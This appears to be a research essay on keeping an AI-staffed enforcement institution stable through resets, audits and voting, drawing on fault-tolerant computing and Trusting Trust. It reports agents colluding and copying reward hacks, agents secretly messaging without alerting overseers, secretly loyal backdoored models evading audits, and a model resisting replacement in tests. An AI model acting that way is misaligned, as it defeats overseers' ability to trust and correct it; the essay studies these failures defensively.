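"Collusion" is a strong word for much of this. As Cahyono acknowledges, accepting a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can satisfy. In most pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule without any explicit agreement. The worrying part is that the agents kept accepting summaries after their reason for doing so had gone. Agents with records full of rejections switched to accepting as soon as a new rule allowed summaries, so repetition alone doesn't explain this.

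The experiment used one kind of task and agents that could see their entire history, and it included only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding might also have stopped sooner.

The enforcer should look for rules that its staff can't follow. Suppose its inspectors may approve a factory only after reading complete production records, but the records never arrive in time. The inspectors will probably start approving factories based on summaries. Getting them the records on time would do more good than punishing them. If that is impossible, someone has to amend the rule, and the founders may not have given anyone the power to do so.

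### Resetting one copy at a time

Staggered resets did better in an earlier calculation, because a panel whose members all restart on the same day is most vulnerable just before that day. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a similar practice in fault-tolerant computing, in which a system regularly restores its machines whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within any short window.

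That condition is hard to meet if experienced copies pass their habits on to fresh ones. Let x be the share of copies that have a bad habit, and suppose a fresh copy picks it up at a rate of bx per day. With a reset of each copy every T days, at staggered times, the earlier formula for the share of time spent drifted gives

x = 1 − (1 − e^(−bxT))/(bxT).

If bT is 2 or less, the only solution is x = 0, and the habit dies out. If bT is larger, the habit can last indefinitely, even if the institution resets every copy on time. Suppose a fresh copy surrounded by colluding ones takes 20 days on average to join them, so b is 0.05. The institution then has to reset each copy at least every 40 days to make the habit die out. If it resets them every 100 days, about 73% of the copies will have the habit at any time.

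Resetting all 11 copies together, along with the records they share, would stop older copies from passing drift to newly reset ones. At the drift rate of 0.001 per day used earlier, with joint resets every 100 days, the chance of a drifted majority would rise to about 0.02% just before each reset. That risk seems acceptable. An institution that needs experienced staff at all times could keep several panels that never read one another's records and reset each whole panel on a different date.

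None of these measures helps for long if the cause of the collusion remains. When Cahyono replaced both agents but kept the same reward, new pairs of DeepSeek agents colluded in 79% of the next five episodes.

### Rule-breaking that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a habit can spread quickly between agents that have made no agreement. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

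When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was marked "rejected", but most still did. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An institution that catches a violation should therefore consider keeping it out of the files that other copies read.

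Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the mark "accepted" as permission, and the cheat gives other agents a method that works where honest code has failed. The second may explain why agents here copied one another so readily, while Cahyono's newcomers never copied their partners once the reward had stopped.

The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

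Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem no agents cheated, so the result depends a good deal on the task.

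Vaid's results suggest that resets can help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Short notes seem to pass on less of a habit than the full histories that misled the models in Menon and colleagues' trading experiment.

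Such experiments put the agents in contact on purpose, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work independently, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Could a few unaffected testers raise the alarm?

One worry is that whatever sways an instance will sway its testers too. Finnveden and colleagues reply that even if most testers are affected, a few unaffected ones could raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset the rest. If each of 20 testers has an independent 10% chance of staying faithful, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But if the cause lies in weights that all 20 share, the chances are not independent, and there may be no faithful tester.

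An unaffected tester also has to report the problem. According to Axios, investigators found that only a handful of the 1,200 OpenAI agents considered alerting the company, and that none did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents most likely to object may never have known about the others. As Anderson points out, an agent probably wouldn't have found them unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 showed that a model can report a problem consistently, at least when reporting it is an obvious option.

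An honest copy's warning helps only if other copies listen. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But when the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no mark. Warnings therefore have to come before the institution approves the practice.

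Anthropic tested a harder case, in which one agent knows something that should change everyone's mind. Groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed which option was right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An institution that put each alarm to a vote might therefore dismiss many justified ones.

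The institution would do better to let any single alarm start an audit automatically. A disloyal copy could abuse this by accusing loyal ones, so the alarm should lead to an investigation and not straight to a reset. The investigators could be fresh copies, which have had no chance to pick up the habit. Cahyono's newcomers refused every time once the reward had stopped, but they gave in when they worked beside an experienced agent and earned the same reward. The institution should therefore replace its investigators after each case and never reward them for agreeing with the staff they investigate.

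Fresh copies don't help if the disposition to coordinate is in the weights, because they have it too. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. The monitors would also need separate incentives, since in Cahyono's mixed pairs a newcomer from another family usually joined in when it shared the reward.

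## What if someone attacks the reference copies, the count or the people in charge?

A government that wants the enforcer to overlook its weapons could, instead of corrupting 11 copies one by one, alter the stored original that every reset reloads, rig the program that counts the votes, or bribe the people who are allowed to amend the charter. The institution can correct a drifted copy because the right values are still stored outside it. An attack on whatever stores those values also removes the means of correction.

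### The parts that everything else relies on

| Part | What someone who captured it could do | Why faithful copies wouldn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored original | Give different values to every copy that resets | Audits would compare the changed copies with the changed original and find a match |
| The program that compares and resets | Report a match where there is none, or load a different file | The true original would sit unused in the archive |
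| The count | Announce any result | Eleven honest votes don't matter if someone else reports the total |
| The briefing | Omit or invent facts until the judge copies give the desired ruling | The copies would judge faithfully, but on a false case |
| The power to amend | Change the charter, the original or the procedures | The copies would faithfully carry out the change |

A corrupted original is especially dangerous because every reset spreads the corruption. Frequent resets leave little time for drift, but they also leave little time to notice a bad original. Suppose the enforcer resets its 11 copies every ten days, at evenly staggered times. Within about five and a half days of the attack, six copies will have reloaded the altered file, giving the attacker a majority. With a reset every 100 days, this would take about 55 days.

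Before each reset, the enforcer could check the file's fingerprint against a record that other people keep. This could gain some time, but someone may have tampered with the program that computes the fingerprint.

### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source

An engineer could read the program's source code to look for tampering. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains why this may not be enough. A compiler translates source code into the executable file that the machine runs, and the compiler is itself a program. Engineers wrote the C compiler in C, so they made each new version by running its source code through the previous one.

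Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, began with a harmless example. To add a symbol for a vertical tab to the language, a programmer writes the tab's character number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate the symbol, so the programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

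A malicious change can persist in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the program would accept an extra password he knew. He also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then remove them from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything would preserve both changes.

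*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a check that uses a second, independently built compiler. In the simplest case, the makers of compiler A say that they built it from its own source code. An engineer first translates that source with the second compiler to produce a new compiler, X. X should do the same job as A, although the two files will differ because the compilers that produced them translate differently. The engineer then uses X to translate A's source again. The result will match A bit for bit if A is an accurate translation of its source, but will differ if A contains a hidden flaw, because the result will lack that flaw.

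Using compiler A to compile its own source would prove nothing, since a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly. The second compiler can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the check on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. The check requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. It shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

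An AI institution or outsiders could run this check on the ordinary programs that compute fingerprints, reload weights and count votes. Wheeler (2010) notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that third parties can test a compiler after its release, and that the evidence is stronger if several do so. If each state that signed the weapons ban ran the check with its own compiler, an attacker would have to plant matching flaws in all of them.

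### Does the check work on a trained AI system?

The nearest thing to source code for a set of weights is the training data and the training program. The founders could have a second team repeat the training on independently built machines and compare the two sets of weights bit by bit. They would have to design the training so that rounding and timing couldn't affect the result, and they would have to pay for the training run twice. The rich, patient institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine could do both.

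But the founders would learn less from a match than an engineer does. Wheeler's check is valuable because people can review source code far more easily than an executable. Nobody can read a language model's training data and work out how the model will treat a particular case, so reviewers could miss a harmful influence even if they had all the data.

If an older AI system wrote or graded some of the training material, it may also pass a hidden flaw to its successor, as a compiler can to the programs it translates. Engineers can substitute one compiler for another because the rules of the programming language determine what the translated program must do, but no such rules determine what an AI system should write as training material. Replacing the older system would therefore produce different weights even if the original was sound. The founders could still compare how the two resulting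 models behave, but a difference wouldn't prove tampering, and two older systems trained on similar data might pass on the same flaw.

### Hidden loyalties

The flaw may be a secret loyalty that someone planted before the founding. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A chief executive could order a company's AI staff to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually into military systems that could stage a coup. The AI systems would pass on the flaw much as Thompson's compiler did. Davidson et al. consider leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal only to them, because then no human would have to know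 about the plan.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They report that experimental secret loyalties can already be trained into openly available models, and that the resulting models can evade audits that examine only inputs and outputs. They also mention a publicly deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behaviour could have arisen unintentionally.

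Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies such loyalties by how narrow their trigger is and how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. At one extreme, the enforcer might approve any shipment that carries a certain code. At the other, it might consider how every decision affects its secret master and lean slightly in the master's favour. Auditors might never hit on the code by chance. They would have more opportunities to notice the bias, but each decision might look defensible.

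If the original is loyal to one person, audits, resets and votes will all protect that loyalty, as they would any other fault in the original. This threatens even an institution meant to last for millennia, because that person could use the first few decades to rewrite its charter.

The founders therefore have to find hidden loyalties before they store the original. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for them, sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent providers. Founders who distrust one another would have good reason to inspect the original thoroughly. Using several providers would keep a hidden loyalty in one company's AI from controlling every vote, but it would bring back the problem of voters whose values differ for innocent reasons.

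### Restoring members faster than an attacker can capture them

Even if the reference copy is sound, an attacker may capture running members one at a time. Castro and Liskov designed their fault-tolerant system for this threat, and it combines audits, resets and votes on a small scale. Several machines hold the same data and carry out the same requests in the same order. A timer regularly interrupts each machine and starts its recovery. The machine then uses fingerprints to compare its data with the other machines' data, and replaces only the parts that are out of date or corrupt.

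Each user of the system counts the machines' answers, so there is no central count for an attacker to capture. If there are ten machines and at most three are faulty, a user accepts a result after receiving it from four of them, since at least one of the four must be honest. This works because honest machines always give identical answers. AI copies may honestly disagree about a hard case, so the method is better suited to protecting the record of their votes than to deciding how they should vote.

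Castro and Liskov still have to trust a few small parts of each machine. A separate chip holds a secret key and signs messages without revealing the key. Memory that an intruder can't alter remotely holds the recovery program and the other machines' public keys. They also assume that an intruder can't slow the timer. They expect these assumptions to hold as long as the intruder can't physically reach the machine. Earlier systems of this kind had to keep the whole program in unalterable memory.

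An intruder who once controlled a machine might have copied its temporary keys, or saved messages to send in its name after it recovers. The machines therefore change those keys regularly and reject old messages. An AI institution that resets a captured copy would likewise have to cancel the copy's passwords and unused votes.

Suppose the enforcer has ten members and can tolerate three captured ones, as the 3f + 1 rule allows. An attacker captures one member every two days, always choosing one that has just been through a reset. With a six-day cycle, the enforcer restores the first captured member just as the attacker takes the fourth, so the attacker never holds more than three. With a ten-day cycle, the attacker holds four members six days after the first capture, and can then send the four matching replies that make a false result look genuine. If each capture takes a days and the group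 tolerates f captured members, the cycle T has to satisfy

T ≤ f · a.

A six-day cycle is only just short enough. If each capture took 47 hours instead of 48, the fourth would come three hours before the first member's reset. A three-day cycle would be much safer, because the attacker could hold at most two members at once.

However, the enforcer can't shorten the cycle indefinitely. Castro and Liskov never restore more than f machines at a time, so that recovery doesn't interrupt the service. With ten members, f is three, so a full cycle takes four batches. If each batch takes a day to reload and test, the shortest possible cycle is four days, and an attacker who captures one member a day will exceed the limit of three.

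Computers can recover much faster than this. In Castro and Liskov's tests with four machines, an attacker might have only 2 to 10 minutes to capture more machines than the system could tolerate, and recovering this often had little effect on the system's speed. An attacker can lengthen that period by flooding the network, so the machines time their own recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long.

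### When one method works on every copy

The calculation assumes that capturing each copy takes fresh effort. If an attacker finds a method that works on every copy, they may capture all ten within minutes. A reset will then help only briefly, because it restores the same weakness. Castro and Liskov concede in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* that replication brings "little benefit" when the machines' failures are strongly correlated.

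Castro and Liskov suggest giving the machines different administrators, locations, operating systems and versions of the service. A bribed administrator would then control only some of the machines, and a flaw in one operating system would expose only those that run it. They also suggest producing a new version of the software at each recovery, so that an attacker has to start over before finishing. Even without this variety, regular recovery stops attacks that take longer than the cycle.

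An AI institution could vary nearly everything around the weights in this way. The weights themselves are harder to vary without risking the original values, so an attacker who finds a kind of input that reliably misleads the original could use it on all the copies, whatever machines they run on. Storing the original in many places protects it from destruction, but also gives attackers more places to steal a copy that they could study for weaknesses.

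### Libraries that check one another

An archive of reference copies can be much slower than the institution that uses it, which makes it easier to defend. Libraries developed LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") to preserve electronic journals. Rosenthal and Reich's *Permanent Web Publishing* describes its first design, which already used far more copies than it needed to survive the expected failures.

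In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) redesigned the system to resist a powerful attacker. Each library keeps its own copy of a journal on a cheap computer. In their simulations, each computer called a poll about every three months and invited 20 others, chosen at random from its list of contacts. Those that voted computed a new fingerprint of their copies. If at least ten voted and no more than three disagreed with the caller's version, the caller kept it. If no more than three agreed, the caller fetched a replacement from one that disagreed. Any other split raised an alarm for the library's staff.

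The slow timetable limits the attacker as well. An attacker can damage a library's copy only when that library calls a poll, so extra computing power doesn't speed up the attack. The computers also have to do demanding calculations to take part, so maintaining many false participants takes a lot of computation.

The team simulated 1,000 computers, with an attacker controlling 1% to 40% of them from the start. The attacker had unlimited computing power and could spend up to 20 simulated years behaving well while placing more of its own machines on the libraries' lists. It then had up to ten years to spread an altered version, and voted for that version only when it could win without raising an alarm.

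An attacker who began with 8% of the machines needed more than 16 years to fill 40% of the places on the libraries' lists. Another year of attack damaged only another 0.8% of the copies. The team called damage irrecoverable if more than half of all the machines were controlled by the attacker or held a bad copy. Irrecoverable damage never occurred when the attacker began with 34% or less of the machines, and it occurred in at most 12% of runs when the attacker began with 35–40%.

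These results depended on each library refreshing 10% of its polling list, at every poll, with machines belonging to organisations its staff knew directly. When libraries refreshed only 4%, an attacker who began with more than about 23% of the machines could cause irrecoverable damage. The team ran each combination of settings with only 11 random seeds, so rare failures below these limits remain possible. These simulations also left out some attacks, such as impersonating a library in the middle of a poll.

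False alarms were rare. Even if every copy suffered unnoticed damage once every five years, an average library would have an alarm only about once in 120 years, so staff could take each one seriously.

This design would suit a file of reference weights, which should never change. It doesn't need a protected record of the founding fingerprint, because the libraries judge a copy by whether it agrees with those of many other independent holders. But an enforcer facing a lethal update to everyone's blood machines can't wait three months for a poll. The institution would have to use the slow system for its archive and a faster, more vulnerable one for its daily decisions.

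### Who may change the original?

The archive would treat a legitimate amendment as damage, so an institution that allows amendments has to let some people bypass its defences. Anyone who controlled those people would control the institution, and its AI staff would loyally enforce the new orders.

The founders could divide this power among several custodians. Suppose nine custodians in different countries hold copies of the original, and seven must approve any change. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least seven are corrupt is about 3 in a million. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that too few can act is about 5%. Requiring only five approvals would reduce that chance to about 0.09%, but would raise the risk of a corrupt change to the same level.

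These figures mean little if one government appoints all nine. Rival governments would make better custodians, because they have reasons to watch one another and probably use different tools. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes AI-enforced treaties between two countries, in which each would need to verify that all the police and military AI systems in both countries were aligned with the treaty. This arrangement would make a secret change harder, but either country could also block a change that both needed.

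Custodians need a way to prove who they are, which is difficult over centuries. Castro and Liskov rely on secret keys inside protected chips. Maniatis and colleagues avoid long-term secrets because they expect secrets to leak eventually and consider recovery from a leak extraordinarily difficult. Their caution seems wiser for a permanent archive. The mathematics behind the keys and fingerprints may also fail. Castro and Liskov used the MD5 fingerprint function and assumed that nobody could find two files with the same fingerprint, but researchers did so in 2004. The custodians would have to replace each method while they could still trust it, and whoever managed the replacement would have an opportunity to substitute another file.

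The founders could also separate the powers in the table above. The people who approve amendments shouldn't keep the archive, and neither group should write the briefings. A waiting period of a year between approval and change would give everyone time to object, but it would also delay urgent corrections. Finnveden and colleagues similarly warn that if one central judge interprets the institution's goals, that judge is a single point of failure. They suggest using several judges and settling their disagreements before the rest of the institution adopts an interpretation.

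Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about defence against outsiders is cybersecurity. They worry that some attacks might cause worldwide problems if power is highly centralised, but not if it is spread out. Elsewhere they argue that a dominant institution could watch everyone closely enough to stop serious threats, and could learn from each attempt it detects.

A successful attack could be permanent, because whoever captured the original and the power to amend it could use the same audits and resets to preserve the new values. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years without a capture, an institution would need a constant annual risk of no more than about one in 100 million. By the rule used for audits, it would take about 300 million years without a capture to show from experience that the risk was that low.

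The requirement is much easier to meet if the institution keeps improving its defences. If the annual risk started at one in 1,000 and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13%. But an institution that had halted technological progress to protect its values would struggle to keep improving its defences.

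## Could an institution that keeps resetting its members still do its work?

Instances get better at their jobs by accumulating experience, and a reset removes that experience along with any drift. After reading ten thousand scholarship applications, an instance may recognise a forged school letter at a glance, but its replacement has to learn this again. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution can't constantly reset every system and still act competently.

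Resets would do little harm to some kinds of work, and Shulman even expected them to make short tasks more productive. Emulations would get tired, bored and distracted as people do, so their managers could save one at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy for each job. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the managers could let one emulation learn the background, save it again, and give each part of the job to a new copy.

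Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that an organisation made up of short-lived copies of a single version would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. The version that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Hanson did think that workers in one narrow range of tasks might all be copies of a single, intensely trained original. An institution could follow that pattern by keeping a saved state for each speciality, but it would then have hundreds of originals to test and protect.

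### Fresh copies in charge of experienced ones

In most human organisations, the most experienced people hold the most power. Finnveden and colleagues would reverse this, giving more power to systems that have hardly changed than to those that have acted and learned for a long time.

Suppose the enforcer of the weapons ban employs an inspector with five years' experience with chemical plants. A supervisor that started work this week reads the inspector's orders before anyone carries them out. It can't tell whether the inspector is right to search one warehouse instead of another, but it can refuse an order to seize a hospital. Such supervisors only have to prevent catastrophes, so they need much less background than the inspector. Copies that count missile silos in satellite pictures need even less, and the enforcer can reset them every day.

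The enforcer would also keep testing the inspector as it learned. If many copies needed the same new information, such as how a new nerve agent works, the enforcer would first teach it to a few of them and check that their goals hadn't changed.

### One interpreter or many?

A supervisor needs a standard to judge by. Each part of the institution could interpret the founders' values for itself, or a few central judges could interpret them for everyone. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour central judges if the goal is very complex. The institution can then put a lot of effort into getting each interpretation right, and an instance that meets an unfamiliar case has reason to ask the judges instead of acting on its own guess. If every office interpreted the charter for itself, the medical office might license the blood machines while the weapons office tried to destroy them.

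Central judges needn't add much work. Suppose the enforcer makes a billion decisions a year, each taking ten minutes, and refers one in 10,000 to a panel of 20 judge copies that each spend ten hours on it. The panels would add about 12% to the time spent on decisions. Distance is a harder problem. An office near the closest star would wait more than eight years for an answer, so it would need its own judges.

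A panel of several central judges avoids relying on any one judge. Whether it is safer than letting each office interpret the charter separately depends on which kind of failure would be worse. Suppose 20 offices each have an independent 1% chance per year of badly misreading the charter, and a central panel has the same chance. On average, the same share of the institution is in error either way. With separate interpretation, at least one office misreads the charter in 18% of years, which is unacceptable if one office can start a war. A central panel misreads it in only 1% of years, but every office then follows the misreading, and there may be nobody left to object.

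### A research project, step by step

Research is a hard case for resets because it needs long, uninterrupted thought. Finnveden and colleagues use research and engineering as their example. If the enforcer wanted a program to inspect every update to the blood machines, their outline would work roughly as follows.

The enforcer starts with a trusted copy that knows nothing about the machines. It tries different ways of teaching copies the medicine and programming they need, looking for the smallest change to the trusted system that adds each skill. It then tests the trained copy thoroughly and, as Shulman suggests, saves it.

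One instance of the trained copy now works on the problem for 100 days. Other copies, which spend perhaps five days each on it, have to approve every insight and design before anyone uses it. At the end, the enforcer keeps the approved work and resets the researcher.

There are far too many possible designs for the reviewers to choose one by an ordinary majority vote. So one or a few copies make proposals, and the others vote on whether each is safe, not whether it is the best possible. Finnveden and colleagues compare this to the rule in some militaries that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

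The benefit comes from reviewers having less time to drift than the researcher. At the drift rate of 0.001 per day used earlier, the researcher has a 9.5% chance of having drifted by day 100, while a reviewer has a 0.5% chance after five days. If a drifted researcher always submits a harmful design and the reviewers miss one in 20, about 0.5% of projects end with a harmful design in use.

### Can a reviewer who knows less recognise a harmful design?

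The answer depends on how often the reviewers miss a harmful action. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the system they test can recognise any harm it can. If the system chooses an action because it sees that the action would damage the institution, the testers should be able to see this too.

The argument is convincing for two systems with the same information, but the reviewers have spent five days on a subject that the researcher has studied for 100 days. Suppose the inspection program ignores timing changes of less than two milliseconds. The researcher learned in its second month that the machines in the heart have to act within one millisecond of each other, but left this out of the summary. Without that fact, the reviewers could think the program's rule is a sensible way to avoid false alarms.

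Checking is often easier than discovering, as when a mathematician takes years to find a proof that others can check in a week. But unlike a proof, which has to show every step, a design can leave out the fact that makes it dangerous. Adding reviewers won't help if none of them knows that fact.

The enforcer could give a second researcher the full 100 days and ask it to attack the design. The second researcher would have the necessary knowledge, but it would also have had the same exposure as the first, so it might be corrupted in the same way. Or the reviewers could reject every feature whose purpose they can't establish for themselves. That would have stopped the two-millisecond rule, but it would also stop many good designs that took 100 days to understand. Transparency tools might solve this problem if they showed the reviewers that the researcher was deliberately withholding something.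 Without them, supervision seems much more reliable for orders whose harm is obvious, such as the hospital seizure, than for advanced engineering.

### What the scheme costs

The table gives an illustrative budget for each 100 days that one researcher runs. A copy-day is one copy running for one day.

| Use of computing | Copy-days |
|---|---|
| Relearning the subject after a reset | 10 |
| Research | 90 |
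| Three reviewers, five days each | 15 |
| Loyalty tests every ten days (300 tests of ten minutes each) | 21 |
| **Total** | **136** |

Each day of research takes about 1.5 copy-days. If the enforcer reset the researcher every 20 days, the researcher would spend ten of them relearning, and a day of research would take 2.7 copy-days. If the resets came every ten days, it would do no research. Reloading a state saved after the first ten days would avoid the relearning, and a day of research would take 1.36 copy-days until the saved knowledge went out of date.

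More frequent resets reduce the time spent drifted but increase the time spent relearning. Let L be the number of days a fresh copy needs to relearn its job, r the daily risk of drift, and k how many times worse a day of drift is than a day of relearning. With a reset every T days, the average daily cost is roughly

L/T + k · rT/2,

and it is lowest when

T = √(2L/(kr)).

With L = 10 and r = 0.001, the best interval between resets is 141 days if k is 1. If k is 100, it falls to 14 days, and the researcher spends about 70% of its time relearning. An institution that fears drift this much will get little done unless it finds a faster way to train its staff.

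Waiting for approval also delays the research. If the researcher has 50 insights in 100 days of work and waits one day for the approval of each, the project takes 150 days. The researcher could keep working during the reviews, but it might then build on an idea that the reviewers later reject. The enforcer could shorten the wait by running the reviewers on faster computers, but adding more reviewers wouldn't help.

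Lost knowledge is harder to measure. A reset preserves the approved designs but often erases hunches and half-remembered dead ends. Suppose each researcher passes on 90% of this unwritten skill, including what it inherited, and adds one unit of its own. The total can never exceed ten units, however many researchers follow. If each passes on half, the limit is two units.

### Why the scheme needs weak rivals

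A rival that skips these safeguards can put all its computing into growth. Suppose it starts at a tenth of the enforcer's size and grows by 30% a year, while the enforcer, which uses a third of its computing for safeguards and relearning, grows by 20%. The rival would catch up in about 29 years.

Shulman feared a stronger version of this pressure. If many groups of emulations competed for survival, and some software changes raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force nearly all the groups to accept those changes. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an institution powerful enough to stop anyone else from building better AI.

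They also give reasons to think an institution could stay stable without giving up too much. An economy run by AGI could be so rich that an institution could devote resources to stability and still give everyone on Earth a very high standard of living. The institution could also start by aiming to stay stable for a few decades, and use that time to learn how to last for centuries.

Resets could even be an advantage if most work consists of short tasks, as Shulman's original argument suggests. For example, the enforcer's satellite analysts might outperform a rival's tired or distracted ones. But the safeguards most hinder the long projects that develop new weapons, chips and AI systems, where falling behind rivals would do the institution the most harm.

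### Would the institution decay anyway?

Even without rivals, an old institution might gradually stop working. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality doesn't ensure stable values, since firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, he says, but it "consistently rots". One reader of his post added that firms age as founders leave and the secrets of their success get lost.

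A regime might try to avoid decay by regularly handing power to younger copies of its leaders. That would deal with leaders who had grown complacent or changed their minds. But much of the decay in an organisation or a large program lies outside any one mind. Rules accumulate exceptions, parts come to depend on one another in ways nobody remembers, and old procedures no longer fit the world. A younger copy would inherit these problems and understand them less well than the leader it replaced.

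The enforcer's resets could make the problem worse. Suppose a fresh copy needs ten days to learn its job when the institution is founded, and one more day each year after that as rulings and procedures pile up. After 90 years it needs 100 days, so a copy that the enforcer resets every 100 days never starts work. The enforcer could simplify its rules, but someone has to understand the old ones well enough to know which are safe to remove, and the resets keep erasing that understanding. Halting change in the outside world would slow the buildup of rulings and procedures, but the world would lose everything that change might have brought.

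Hanson offers little evidence about how quickly a system designed to last would decay, because neither firms nor ordinary software has ever had millions of patient workers whose only job was maintenance. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human regimes are quite stable, even though their staff are far from fully committed to the regime's goals. But none of those regimes has lasted anywhere near a million years, so the examples on both sides leave the question open.

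### Would resets and tests wrong the AI systems?

If the institution's members can be harmed, their suffering may be its worst effect. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether such an institution would be "a moral catastrophe". They say only that minds very different from ours may be harmed by different things, that it might well be possible to design systems that aren't hurt by resets and tests, and that unscrupulous people could build the institution either way.

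How bad a reset is depends partly on what matters in survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, rather than strict identity. Shulman suggests that, on a view like this, deleting an emulation and starting the copy saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey he cites, slightly more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The comparison with a forgotten evening is weaker for the scholarship reader, which would lose ten years.

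Shulman's emulations would agree to their own deletion, either because they care little about the survival of one particular copy or because they would die for the cause, as some soldiers do. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are warier of consent in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but add that consent may not protect an AI engineered to agree. An unusually compliant mind could also copy itself until it formed "an enormous exploited underclass". An institution that selects members for willingness to be deleted would run this risk.

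Tests could do more harm than resets. In the budget above, each researcher goes through 3,000 tests every 100 days, including some designed to simulate crises or provoke disloyalty. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, if it produces any. If so, putting a thousand identical copies through a frightening test would be a thousand times as bad as testing one, and the repeated testing that audits need for statistical confidence would multiply the harm. The institution could reduce this harm by starting with harmless tests that take little compute and using the worst ones only when there are other signs of trouble.

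### What developers do with retired models

Nobody knows whether current AI systems have experiences that matter. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude matters morally (Fortune, 2026). The company has nevertheless taken some steps on the models' behalf, partly for safety.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional tests where it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other option, it sometimes acted in ways the company found worrying. This matters for an AI institution that resets its members, because an instance that wants to avoid its next reset has a motive to hide its drift from the auditors.

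Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about being retired but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, both of which Anthropic then provided.

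Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model, and that Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic doesn't promise this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

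Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to the retirements themselves. Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, but suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training shapes what a model says about its retirement, so its answers are weak evidence of any experience behind them. For the same reason, an institution couldn't learn much by asking its members whether they minded being reset.

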